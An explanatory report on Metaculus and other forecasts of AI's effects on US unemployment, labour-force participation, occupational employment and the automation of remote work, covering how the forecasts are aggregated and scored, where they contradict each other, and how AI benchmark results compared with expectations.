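# Metaculus forecasts on AI, US unemployment, labour-force participation and the automation of remote work

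## What does Metaculus ask about AI and jobs, and how are its numbers made?

Metaculus is a public forecasting website started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Volunteers and a small number of paid forecasters put probabilities on questions about the future. Each question has a closing date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus lists AI among its main subjects, and its users were already forecasting AI's effects on work before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2026 the company opened the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub (the Labor Hub), a page of forecasts about American jobs, pay and education for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

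### Three labour statistics

The best-known number about jobs, the unemployment rate, leaves out everyone without a job who has stopped looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that publishes it, defines it as the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed, and the labour force consists only of people who have a job or are looking for one. Two other figures cover the whole adult population. As Pew Research Center defines them, the labour-force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, and the employment-population ratio is the share who have a job. (Both leave out soldiers and people in institutions such as prisons.)

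If 62 of 100 adults are in the labour force and 59 of them have jobs, participation is 62%, the employment-population ratio is 59%, and unemployment is 3 out of 62, or 4.8%. The employment-population ratio always equals participation times one minus the unemployment rate, which here is 0.62 × 0.952 = 0.59. If five of the 59 then lose their jobs, the effect on the unemployment rate depends on whether they look for new work.

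| Per 100 adults | At the start | Five lose jobs and look for new ones | Five lose jobs and give up looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 59 | 54 | 54 |
| Looking for work | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Participation rate | 62% | 62% | 57% |
| Employment-population ratio | 59% | 54% | 54% |

In the last column one worker in twelve has lost a job, and unemployment has risen by half a point.

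Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026, when US payrolls shrank by 6,000 yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Participation fell to 61.8% (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) and the employment-population ratio was 59.3% (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026), so the example of 100 adults above is close to the actual US proportions.

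A forecast of falling labour-force participation is not necessarily a forecast about automation, because people leave the labour force for many reasons besides AI. Participation peaked at 67.3% in early 2000, and Pew Research Center attributes part of the long decline since then to retiring Baby Boomers.

### From individual forecasts to one number

Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question by entering a probability. For a question about a quantity, such as the number of software developers in 2035, they use sliders to shape a curve that shows how likely they think each value is. Some questions let users assign some of the probability to values outside the given range.

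Metaculus then combines the forecasts into its headline number, the Community Prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with recent ones weighted more. The site excludes bots, keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. As a rule of thumb, Metaculus says, about √N people have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. On a question with 38 forecasters, that is about six people, and the six newest forecasts carry about 45% of the total weight. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it.

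Metaculus scores forecasters once the answer to a question is known. If the score were simply the probability a person had given to the right answer, people could expect to score higher by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six. Under that rule, answering 5% would have a better expected score than answering 17%, the true probability. Metaculus avoids this by using logarithms. Its Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the person gave to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores zero. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and enters 80%, expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28 points. Entering 90% cuts the expected score to 21, and entering 99% cuts it to −34. Tournaments use a second measure, the Peer score, which compares a person's logarithmic score with everyone else's on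 the same question.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money. On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. The share price serves as the probability, and one confident trader with enough cash can move it. Metaculus counts each person once, though it gives recent forecasts more weight. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that an expert therefore can't outweigh a stranger who is guessing.

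### Where the questions come from

Metaculus's questions on AI and work arrived in four batches. Users wrote the oldest ones, and a few of these predate ChatGPT, so they are useful for tracking how opinion has changed. The second batch dates from October 2024 and belongs to Threshold 2030, a conference on the economics of advanced AI. The AI Diffusion community, a group on the site, added questions in July 2025, and the Labor Hub followed nine months later. Any registered user can propose a question, but moderators choose and edit the proposals, and only administrators decide each question's outcome.

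The Hub draws its forecasts from a contest that *Labor Automation Tournament* (christian, 2026) announced on 7 April, two weeks before the Hub opened. The contest has 93 questions if each target year counts separately: 14 about 2027, 40 about 2030 and 39 about 2035. Metaculus built the Hub with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. It also took advice from more than thirty people at universities, think tanks and foundations, but does not present any of them as endorsing the results.

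For its questions on particular jobs, Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* uses the BLS's yearly survey of employment and wages in 830 occupations. Metaculus picked 15 groups from the survey, including nurses, construction workers, lawyers and software developers. It wanted large, varied occupations, some that researchers rate as highly exposed to AI and some as barely exposed, plus those the press discusses most. The BLS advises caution in using this survey to follow trends. In response, Metaculus holds the 2025 job categories fixed and will convert later data back to them if the classification changes.

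Anyone can take part, and Metaculus also pays five Pro Forecasters to forecast and explain their reasoning. Pro Forecasters need top scores over at least 75 resolved questions and a history of clear comments. The *Labor Automation Tournament* announcement divides $35,000 in prize money into three pools. Good comments earned a share of $5,000 this year, whether or not they turn out to be right. Accuracy on questions closing by the end of 2030 earns a share of $10,000, payable in 2031. The remaining $20,000 is for the long-term questions and will be paid in 2036.

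### Forecasts about AI that do not mention AI

Only four of the 93 questions have AI in their titles. Two are about how many Americans will use AI daily at work, and two are about employment if AI progress stalls. The rest are about plain statistics, such as the number of registered nurses, the average working week and the labour share of national income.

A forecasting question needs an answer that somebody can look up, and nobody publishes the number of jobs that AI has eliminated. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives the example of a bet on whether AI had caused Cheerios sales to double, which no one could settle because we can't observe what sales would have been without AI. But anyone can check whether employment in a named occupation has fallen below a set level.

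But the Hub presents its forecasts as forecasts of AI's impact, so Metaculus has to argue for the connection separately. It concedes that AI cannot be the only cause and offers three kinds of evidence that AI is the main one. First, the BLS projects that US employment will grow by about 3% over the decade despite an ageing population. Metaculus treats this as roughly what would happen without much AI, and attributes most of the gap between this projection and its forecasters' lower figure to AI. Second, Metaculus cites comments from its Pro Forecasters. One expects "rising technological unemployment", and another thinks that if AI stopped improving, the labour market could absorb the changes without losing much employment. Third, Metaculus has asked for conditional forecasts, which assume either that AI stagnates or that the economy keeps growing. It has promised to compare the results but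 has not yet done so.

The written explanations are probably the best of this evidence because they show some forecasters' reasoning, though they come from a handful of people and Metaculus selected the quotations. The comparison with the BLS is weaker because two forecasts made by different people with different methods can differ for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, 47,000 new jobs a month is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising. A forecaster who expected immigration to stay that low could easily make a forecast below the BLS projection without considering AI.

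### How far to trust the method on this subject

Metaculus generally defends its accuracy by pointing to its record. When the Community Prediction has put events at 70%, about 70% of them have happened, and the combined forecast beats nearly every individual over many questions. The usual explanation is that people's errors cancel out. Metaculus adds that this works only if the group doesn't lean the same way, and people who are drawn to a forecasting site and have a strong interest in AI may lean the same way on this subject.

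Metaculus's record on AI questions covers fewer questions and is less accurate than its overall record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the company's own defence, reported a Brier score of 0.207 over 64 yes-or-no questions in May 2023. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The AI forecasts did better than that but much worse than the 0.108 that the Community Prediction achieved on all questions resolved in 2021, although the AI questions may have been harder. None of the 64 questions can have tested a ten-year forecast, because the site was less than ten years old.

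Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, but on 79 of the Labor Hub's 93 questions they won't find out until the figures for 2030 or 2035 appear. Metaculus acknowledges that these questions run longer than its usual ones and that past performance doesn't guarantee future accuracy. It argues that the alternative is mostly individual punditry, which an average of many scored forecasters is likely to beat. That seems a good reason to prefer the Hub to a columnist, but it doesn't show how large the Hub's own errors will be.

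Prize money does little to encourage accuracy when forecasters must wait a decade for it. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticizes Metaculus contests on these subjects for having few participants and small rewards. A Metaculus employee replied in a comment that $30,000 of the prize fund is for accuracy and that the company also pays its professionals. Still, if sixty people split the long-term pool equally, each would get about $330 a decade from now. *Metaculus Launches the Forecasting Our World In Data Project* describes an earlier contest that offered prizes for accuracy at one and three years, and for good analysis at ten years and beyond. Real-money markets also struggle with long horizons, since traders want at least the interest they could earn elsewhere while their cash is tied up.

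The prize formula could also encourage forecasters to misstate their beliefs about AI and jobs. Each person's share depends on the square of their total Peer score. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper", meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, for a tournament with enough independent questions. The Hub's questions are far from independent. If AI stalls, employment will probably beat the forecasts in most of the exposed occupations at once, so someone chasing the prize could gain by making extreme forecasts that all assume the same course for AI. Metaculus can reduce the problem by giving closely related questions less weight, and it says its forecasters care more about being right than about the money.

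The crowd is also small. On the statistics dashboard that Metaculus (2026) publishes for the Hub, the rows for 5 December show between 25 and 63 forecasters per question, with a median of 38. The legend gives a median of 27, the same as in June, and seems to be out of date. Questions about 2035 have more forecasters than the matching ones about 2030 (61 against 42 for total employment), and the rule on lapsing probably explains much of the difference. A forecast made in April expires after about six months on a question that closes in 2030, but lasts nearly a year on a 2035 question. Some of the extra forecasters on the 2035 questions may therefore not have looked at them since spring.

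*Metaculus and medians* argues that the median hides extreme forecasts and the people who make them, which matters when the extreme forecast is mass unemployment. Metaculus accepts that the single figures on the Hub mask disagreement. To address this, its dashboard shows two things for every question: the middle half of the combined forecast (the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile) and a separate measure of how far apart the forecasters are. The separate measure is useful because a wide range can come from forecasters who are all unsure or from two camps who are each quite sure of opposite things. Disagreement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, the probability in a typical forecaster's curve would have to shift to match the combined curve, as a percentage of the question's range. The median distance across the December rows is 8.1%, compared with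 the 5.5% given in the legend.

The median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours, slightly below today's figure of about 38, but the median alone doesn't show how widely the forecasts are spread. The middle half runs from 31.6 to 38.8 hours, and the typical forecaster, out of 47, has a curve nearly four hours away from the combined curve.

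## How much unemployment and how much loss of work do forecasters expect?

In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that US unemployment would reach 10% before 2031. The rate was 4.0% in November, and since monthly records began in 1948 it has reached 10% only in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. The median forecast on the Labor Hub seems much milder, with US employment in 2030 less than 1% below its 2025 level. These two forecasts are roughly compatible, but some of Metaculus's other forecasts about work contradict each other, so anyone who looks up a single question can badly misjudge what the site's users expect.

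The table below covers the questions outside the Hub. Most of the readings date from June 2026, when Metaculus listed them beside *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?*

| Question | Latest forecast (middle half) | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% before 2031 | 50% | 59 | June 2026 |
| Average unemployment rate in 2027 | 6.2% | 17 (in October 2025) | Early 2026 |
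| Recent graduates' unemployment at 20% or more for three months before 2030 | 34% | 46 | November 2025 |
| Participation rate, October 2030 | 58.7% (50.9 to 62.8) | 44 | August 2026 |
| Participation rate, January 2035 | 50.1% (38.9 to 58.8) | 9 | June 2026 |
| Average participation rate, 2040–2049 | 42% | 16 | June 2026 |
| Date when participation falls below 10% | March 2072 (August 2043 to 2197) | 48 | June 2026 |
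| Employment-population ratio below 50% before 2027 | 0.2% | 110 | June 2026 |
| Employment-population ratio below 51.3%, its Covid low, in 2030 | 5% | 49 | June 2026 |
| Employment-population ratio below 30% before 2030 | 1% | 36 | June 2026 |
| Employment-population ratio five years after AGI | 41.2% (25 to 56.3) | 27 | November 2025 |

Forecasters are most pessimistic about participation. It was 61.8% in November 2026, so a fall to 50.1% by January 2035 would take roughly one adult in nine out of the labour force. The last row assumes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) arrives. Even then, forecasters expect 41.2% of adults to have jobs five years later, about 70% of today's share.

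The forecast for 2027 already looks too high. Metaculus' *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022) stood at 6.2% early this year, according to *AI Employment Futures*, a web page that tracks such numbers. Unemployment would have to rise by two points almost immediately to average that much. The economist Guy Berger expects it to keep falling into early 2027 (*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026). FRED's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate, Range, Midpoint* puts the midpoint of Federal Reserve officials' June projections for late 2027 at 4.3%. Few people have answered the Metaculus question, and the 6.2% reading dates from last winter, so it can't reflect the jobs data published since then.

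### The Labor Hub's forecasts

The Hub's forecasts are newer. Each cell below gives the median, the middle half (25th to 75th percentile) and the number of forecasters, as Metaculus reported them on 5 December 2026.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, change from 2025 | 0% (−2.31 to 1.82; 46) | −0.94% (−6.18 to 3.19; 42) | −2.24% (−11.34 to 4.54; 61) |
| The same, if AI stagnates | – | +0.86% (−3.44 to 4.93; 36) | +0.69% (−5.16 to 6.00; 48) |
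| The same, if GDP grows | – | −0.41% (−5.54 to 4.08; 31) | −1.18% (−10.04 to 5.18; 41) |
| Long-term unemployment rate | – | 2.78% (1.50 to 4.91; 35) | 3.92% (2.23 to 7.03; 50) |
| New graduates' unemployment rate | 7.90% (5.99 to 10.06; 38) | 9.47% (7.09 to 11.74; 39) | 10.52% (7.89 to 13.63; 54) |
| New graduates' underemployment rate | 45.3% (41.8 to 49.2; 45) | 47.7% (43.4 to 51.6; 43) | 55.8% (47.2 to 64.2; 63) |

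Forecasters expect a small fall in employment of 2.24% over ten years, but their range extends further below that figure than above it. They give a one-in-four chance that employment in 2035 will be at least 11% below its 2025 level, and the same chance that it will be at least 4.5% above it.

The forecast for long-term unemployment is more worrying than the one for total employment. It implies that by 2035 the long-term unemployed will make up nearly as large a share of the labour force as all unemployed people do today. If the labour force stayed the same size, a 2.24% fall in employment would put the unemployment rate at about 6.4%, and three-fifths of the unemployed would be long-term unemployed.

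Forecasters expect new graduates to fare worst. Their reasons under Metaculus' *What will the unemployment rate among new graduates be* include AI replacing junior jobs and the rate's rise from 3.7% to 5.4% since 2018. The Hub's median forecast for underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't normally need a degree, rises above one half by 2035.

A separate Metaculus question, *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), had a 34% chance of the rate reaching 20% or more for three months before 2030. The Hub's forecast is much lower, with only a 25% chance that new graduates' unemployment in 2030 will exceed 11.7%, so the chance of 20% must be smaller still. Both could be right if graduate unemployment soared in 2028 or 2029 and then dropped quickly, but that would be odd if AI were the cause, since AI that had replaced junior staff in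 2028 would still be there in 2030. The Hub's forecast is probably the better guide because it is thirteen months newer.

### How much of the decline comes from AI?

Metaculus asked its forecasters to predict employment on the assumption that AI's benchmark performance stays at about its 2026 level. The median forecast for the change in employment in 2035 is +0.69% with that assumption and −2.24% without it. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, or about five million jobs.

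AI affects the lower end of the forecast more than the upper end. If AI stagnates, the lower quartile for 2035 rises by 6.2 points, from −11.34% to −5.16%, while the upper quartile rises by only 1.5 points. So forecasters seem to see continued AI progress mainly as a risk of a very bad outcome, and most of that risk doesn't show in the medians.

The 2.9-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect forecasters expect AI to have. Different groups answered the two questions, 61 people on one and 48 on the other, which could explain part of the difference. Metaculus plans to address this by comparing forecasts from its Pro Forecasters alone.

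Assuming that AI stagnates also changes people's expectations about more than AI. On the Metaculus question that makes this assumption, forecasters mention economic crashes and a fall in the value of technology companies. On a related question, which assumes that AI funding stagnates, forecasters compare the situation to the dot-com bust. A crash would eliminate jobs, which lowers the stagnation forecast and makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. Existing AI would also remain available under stagnation. One forecaster points out that a model as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could become cheap enough in a few years to run for hours, so AI could replace some workers even if its capabilities stopped improving.

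The official projections suggest that AI accounts for less of the decline than Metaculus has argued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show employment growing by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, which is 5.7 points above the Hub's median. When Metaculus forecasters assume that AI stagnates, their forecast is still 2.8 points below the official figure, so further AI progress explains only about half of the gap rather than most of it. Some of the other half may come from the spread of today's AI. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, as forecasters also cite falling birth rates under Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*.

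The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official number is a scenario rather than a forecast. It assumes full employment in 2035, so it could not show mass unemployment. It also assumes that technology advances at its historical pace, and the Bureau warns that its methods would probably fail if progress were much faster.

The risk of recession may explain nearly half of the employment decline forecast on the Hub. When forecasters assume that GDP grows, their median for 2035 is −1.18% instead of −2.24%, so they think employment could shrink even in a growing economy.

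### Do the forecasts fit together?

The Hub has no question about the overall unemployment rate, but its employment forecast implies about a 25% chance of unemployment of 10% or more in 2030, if the labour force stays the same size. Unemployment averaged 4.3% in 2025, so 95.7 of every 100 people in the labour force had jobs. The Hub's lower quartile for 2030 is a 6.18% fall in employment, which would leave 95.7 × 0.9382 = 89.8 with jobs and 10.2 without.

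The 50% forecast comes from *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?*, a question that a user called txmerritt wrote in 2023. It resolves yes if unemployment reaches 10% in any month before 2031, whatever the cause, so its probability should be higher than the Hub's. Unemployment has reached that level in three episodes in 78 years, which implies about a 16% chance of another in the four and a half years from June 2026. Adding that to the Hub's 25% gives 41%, which is probably too high because the Hub's forecasters will already have allowed for some recessions. So 50% looks somewhat high, though it doesn't contradict the Hub's forecast.

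The result depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed labour force. If half of the people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, the same 6.18% fall would raise unemployment to only 7.5%. Official figures show the labour force shrinking, but Berger argues that it probably isn't shrinking yet.

The question also doesn't require AI to be the cause of 10% unemployment. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2023?*, resolved yes because of Covid. The crowd's Baseline score on it was −57, the score that a constant forecast of 34% would have earned.

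**Participation and the employment-population ratio.** Two forecasts about 2030 can't both be right. Forecasters give a 5% chance that the employment-population ratio will fall below its Covid low of 51.3% in 2030. But Metaculus' *What will be the labor force participation rate (total 16 and older)* has a lower quartile of 50.9% for October 2030, which means a 25% chance that participation will be that low or lower. Everyone with a job is in the labour force, so the ratio can't exceed the participation rate, and the chance of it falling below 51.3% must be at least 25%.

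The terms of the questions don't explain the difference. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)* counts a fall in any month, "due to AI or otherwise", and stays open until 31 December 2030, so it covers October 2030. The real gap is wider than 25% against 5%, because some people in the labour force are always unemployed. With unemployment at 4%, the ratio would drop below 51.3% if participation fell below 53.4% (51.3 ÷ 0.96). Interpolating between the lower quartile and the median of the participation forecast gives that about a 33% chance.

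The 5% is much more believable. People who enter a forecast for a quantity often leave the curve too wide, or don't come back to narrow it. In March 2025, the middle half of the forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the labor force participation rate (total 16 and older)* (2019) ran from 58.3% to 65.3% for October 2025, seven months away. The actual rate stayed between 62.2% and 62.4% from May to September that year, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate (CIVPART)*. Forecasters left a seven-point range for a rate that barely moves, so their lower quartile for 2030 is weak evidence that they fear a collapse.

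Professional economists also expect a much smaller decline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records. The economists' median forecast for labour-force participation at the start of 2030 was 61.0%, and their pooled forecasts gave only a 10% chance of a rate below 56.9%. On average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they expect businesses to take a long time to adopt it.

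The 5% is also consistent with the even odds on 10% unemployment, because at today's participation rate unemployment would have to reach 17% before the ratio fell below 51.3%.

Forecasters disagree most about how many people will be working in 2035. Labour-force participation was 62.4% in September 2025. A rate of 50.1% would mean about a fifth fewer workers (50.1 ÷ 62.4 = 0.80) if the population and the unemployment rate stayed the same. The Hub's median forecast is a 2% fall in employment.

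Population growth explains part of the difference, since a smaller share of a larger population can be the same number of people. Calculated Risk's *Question 4 for 2026* (2025) gives the official projection for participation in 2034 as 61.1%. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) puts participation in 2024 at 62.6% and attributes the decline to ageing. The same set of projections has employment growing by 3.1%, which implies that the adult population grows by about 5.6% (1.031 × 62.6 ÷ 61.1). Even with that growth, participation of 50.1% would mean 15% fewer workers. Both medians could be right only if the adult population grew by about 22% in ten years.

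Most of the rest probably comes from the number of forecasters. Metaculus had nine on the 2035 participation question in June. Its weighting formula gives the three most recent of nine forecasts 56% of the weight, so three forecasters who agreed could set the median. The Hub's employment question for 2035 has 61 forecasters.

Some of the longest-range forecasts may also be old. Metaculus' *What will be the average US labor force participation rate* (2021), the question about the 2040s, stays open for 28 years. A forecast on it lapses after almost three years, so some of the 16 forecasts behind the 42% figure may date from 2023.

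The median forecast of nine people on Metaculus is that labour-force participation will be 50% in 2035. They could be right, but this is far lower than specialists expect. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 55% for 2050, even when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

### Why the Pro Forecasters disagree

Metaculus' paid forecasters disagree about how much work will disappear. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that one of them, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to be about 11% lower by 2035, close to the crowd's lower quartile. Saloky argues that AI saves labour and benefits the owners of capital, and that it will advance faster than the economy finds new uses for workers.

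Saloky's figure allows for discouraged workers who leave the labour force. If employment fell by 11% and everyone who lost work kept looking for it, unemployment would rise from 4.3% to almost 15%. If they all stopped looking, it would rise to 4.8%.

Patrick Molgaard thinks AI may displace workers more slowly than its abilities would suggest. Molgaard gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made their work nearly obsolete. Molgaard expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace older ones, and many jobs to include many uncommon tasks that AI takes time to learn. Molgaard also doubts that AI caused most of the layoffs blamed on it so far.

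Jobs in the photographic example halved in five years, a decline of 13% a year. If a fifth of American jobs shrank at that rate, total employment would be 10% lower after five years unless other jobs replaced them. That is nearly Saloky's forecast, in half the time. Molgaard's case for a mild outcome therefore depends on few occupations declining at once, or on new work appearing quickly.

Another forecaster quoted on the Metaculus Hub expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because they still have a part that only a person can do, and because cheaper services create extra demand for workers. By 2035, this forecaster thinks, AI will have improved enough to outweigh both effects, and the average over all scenarios is "mass unemployment, relative to our standard of ~4%". The forecaster also thinks a backlash could slow AI down and leave unemployment at a typical level.

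## When do forecasters expect AI to do remote work, and how many workers would it replace?

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs meet this definition and account for about 46% of all wages. Automating these jobs would not require robots, so AI could plausibly take them over before nursing or bricklaying.

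Dingel and Neiman's 37% may be too high for estimating how many workers AI could replace. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, used a language model to label every task in a US government database of occupations. The model classed 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all of their top five tasks classed as remote. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs people could do from home in a pandemic, when a video call with a doctor was good enough, but an employer considering replacing the doctor with AI would probably apply a stricter standard.

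Forecasts also differ in whether they are about capability (AI being able to do a job) or displacement (people losing the job to it). Manifold, a prediction site that runs mainly on play money, has had a market on each. The capability market, *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, refers to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of AI systems that a company could take on like a new remote employee. It resolves yes if anyone has built one, even for internal use only. In December 2024, traders put the chance at 61%.

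Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* stood at 6% in July 2025, with 19 traders. It resolves yes only if, by 1 January 2027, AI has fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally require a human. A single exception would make it resolve no, so even 6% looks high. Neither market is much help in estimating how many remote workers would lose their jobs once a drop-in worker exists.

### The dates for general AI

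Metaculus seems to have no question on when AI could do most remote jobs. People often quote its dates for general AI instead, especially the one from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In June 2026, the median forecast was 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI (middle half November 2026 to March 2032) and February 2033 for general AI (middle half March 2029 to June 2041). About 1,700 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, far more than for any of the questions about jobs.

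To count as weakly general AI on Metaculus, a single unified system must pass for human in conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test, with images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria. It must also assemble a complicated model car.

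The general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car, which remote jobs don't involve, so AI could do most remote jobs years before the question resolves. The question could also resolve first, because none of its tests involves working on one project for weeks or remembering what a client wanted last month.

The weakly general date has also moved later while AI was improving quickly, which is the opposite of what a measure of AI progress should do. According to Metaculus, the date was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, and by June 2026 it had slipped by fourteen months. Perhaps forecasters had noticed that nobody was rushing to run the tests.

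Metaculus also has questions based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates most cognitive work by 2027 or 2028. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) describes them as covering milestones in AI capabilities, competition between countries and government oversight. They don't give a date for when AI will automate remote jobs either.

### Delegating work and losing it

The most direct forecasts come from the Threshold 2030 conference of October 2024, which brought together 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), the median forecast of 20 forecasters was that 84% of US remote workers will delegate complex tasks of more than an hour to AI at least three times a week in 2030. In *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, 15 forecasters in the conference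 group expected AI to have replaced 9.75% of workers end to end by 2030 (middle half 4.3% to 19.9%). Metaculus also put this question to the public, and in July 2025 the median of 22 forecasters was 14.1% (middle half 6.2% to 27.6%).

The 84% and the 9.75% are compatible. Three one-hour tasks could be as little as three hours of a 38-hour week, or 8% of someone's work. The 84% also leaves out anyone AI has already replaced, since they would no longer be remote workers. Even if AI had replaced half of all remote workers, 100% of those left could be delegating tasks to it.

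If the replacement forecast of 9.75% of all workers refers to American workers, and if everyone replaced had a remote job, it would equal about a quarter of the people in the jobs Dingel and Neiman classify as remote. On the same assumptions, the public forecast of 14.1% would equal 38% of them. The Labor Hub's forecasters expect total employment in 2030 to be only about 1% below its 2025 level, so they and the replacement forecasters can both be right only if most of the replaced workers find other jobs.

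These forecasts are old, though, few people made them, and there is no official count of replaced workers to check them against.

### Forecasts for jobs done on computers

The Hub's questions about single occupations are easier to check. The table gives the median forecast change from 2025, the middle half of forecasts and the number of forecasters, as Metaculus reported them on 5 December 2026. The last column gives the median forecast for hourly pay, based on 36 to 39 forecasters per occupation. Metaculus doesn't ask about construction pay.

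| | Jobs in 2030 | Jobs in 2035 | Pay in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.65% (−21.86 to 5.30; 45) | −10.41% (−31.77 to 4.86; 61) | +9.65% |
| Financial specialists | −3.26% (−14.29 to 4.11; 36) | −9.66% (−26.79 to 3.62; 48) | +10.02% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.26% (−14.94 to 6.79; 35) | −8.79% (−27.21 to 3.10; 45) | +5.16% |
| Designers | −4.90% (−14.96 to 5.06; 33) | −7.88% (−25.74 to 6.15; 50) | +4.22% |
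| Registered nurses | +7.68% (0.31 to 17.91; 43) | +11.79% (1.36 to 28.66; 56) | +10.79% |
| Construction workers | +2.50% (−8.17 to 10.66; 35) | −0.71% (−16.29 to 11.64; 48) | – |

Forecasters expect about a tenth of software jobs to disappear in ten years, with a 25% chance that nearly a third will. This is a much smaller loss than the Threshold forecasts imply. If AI had replaced a quarter of remote workers by 2030, software developers would presumably be among them, but the Hub's forecasters give only a 25% chance that developer jobs will be down by 22% or more that year.

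Median pay would rise for the developers who remain. Multiplying the two medians for 2035 gives 0.896 × 1.097 = 0.98, so total pay for software developers would be only about 2% lower than in 2025. AI might raise pay by making each developer more productive. Median pay could also rise without anyone getting a raise, if junior jobs were cut first.

The expected job losses don't depend only on whether people work at a computer. Forecasters expect 5% more engineers by 2035. They expect 6.5% fewer labourers and movers, a bigger fall than the 5.2% they expect for lawyers. Metaculus attributes the expected losses in warehouses to better robots. Researchers rate teaching as highly exposed to AI, but forecasters expect only 3% fewer teachers because parents and schools will want a person in the room.

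In the Hub's first round, Metaculus reported a forecast decline of 17.2% by 2035 for the most exposed occupations, based on the average of the three with the lowest forecasts. The same calculation gives a decline of 8.3% for June and 9.6% for December. The first figure probably reflected the views of a small early group, and it is nearly twice what forecasters now expect.

Metaculus has one other question directly about office work, which is whether employment in finance and professional services will fall by more than 1% in a single month before 2030. Metaculus put the probability at 6% in June 2026, but another reading there is 48%. Both figures are listed with 11 forecasters, so neither deserves much weight.

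### How forecasts of AI's abilities turned out

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing AI directly on remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI took 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

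When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the record rose to 4.17% and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports a score of 41.3%.

Some of the progress came from better set-ups around the models. In July, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, checking each piece of work and sending it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

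Traders had thought such a result possible but unlikely. In February 2026, those on Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave a 33% chance of a score of 40% or more by the end of the year, and their median forecast was about 30%. The market counts only scores that the index's makers publish, and the AI must not cost more than a human would, so Anthropic's own figure may not settle it. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* considered 2027 the most likely year, with a 65% chance, though only seven people had traded.

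Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on other tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

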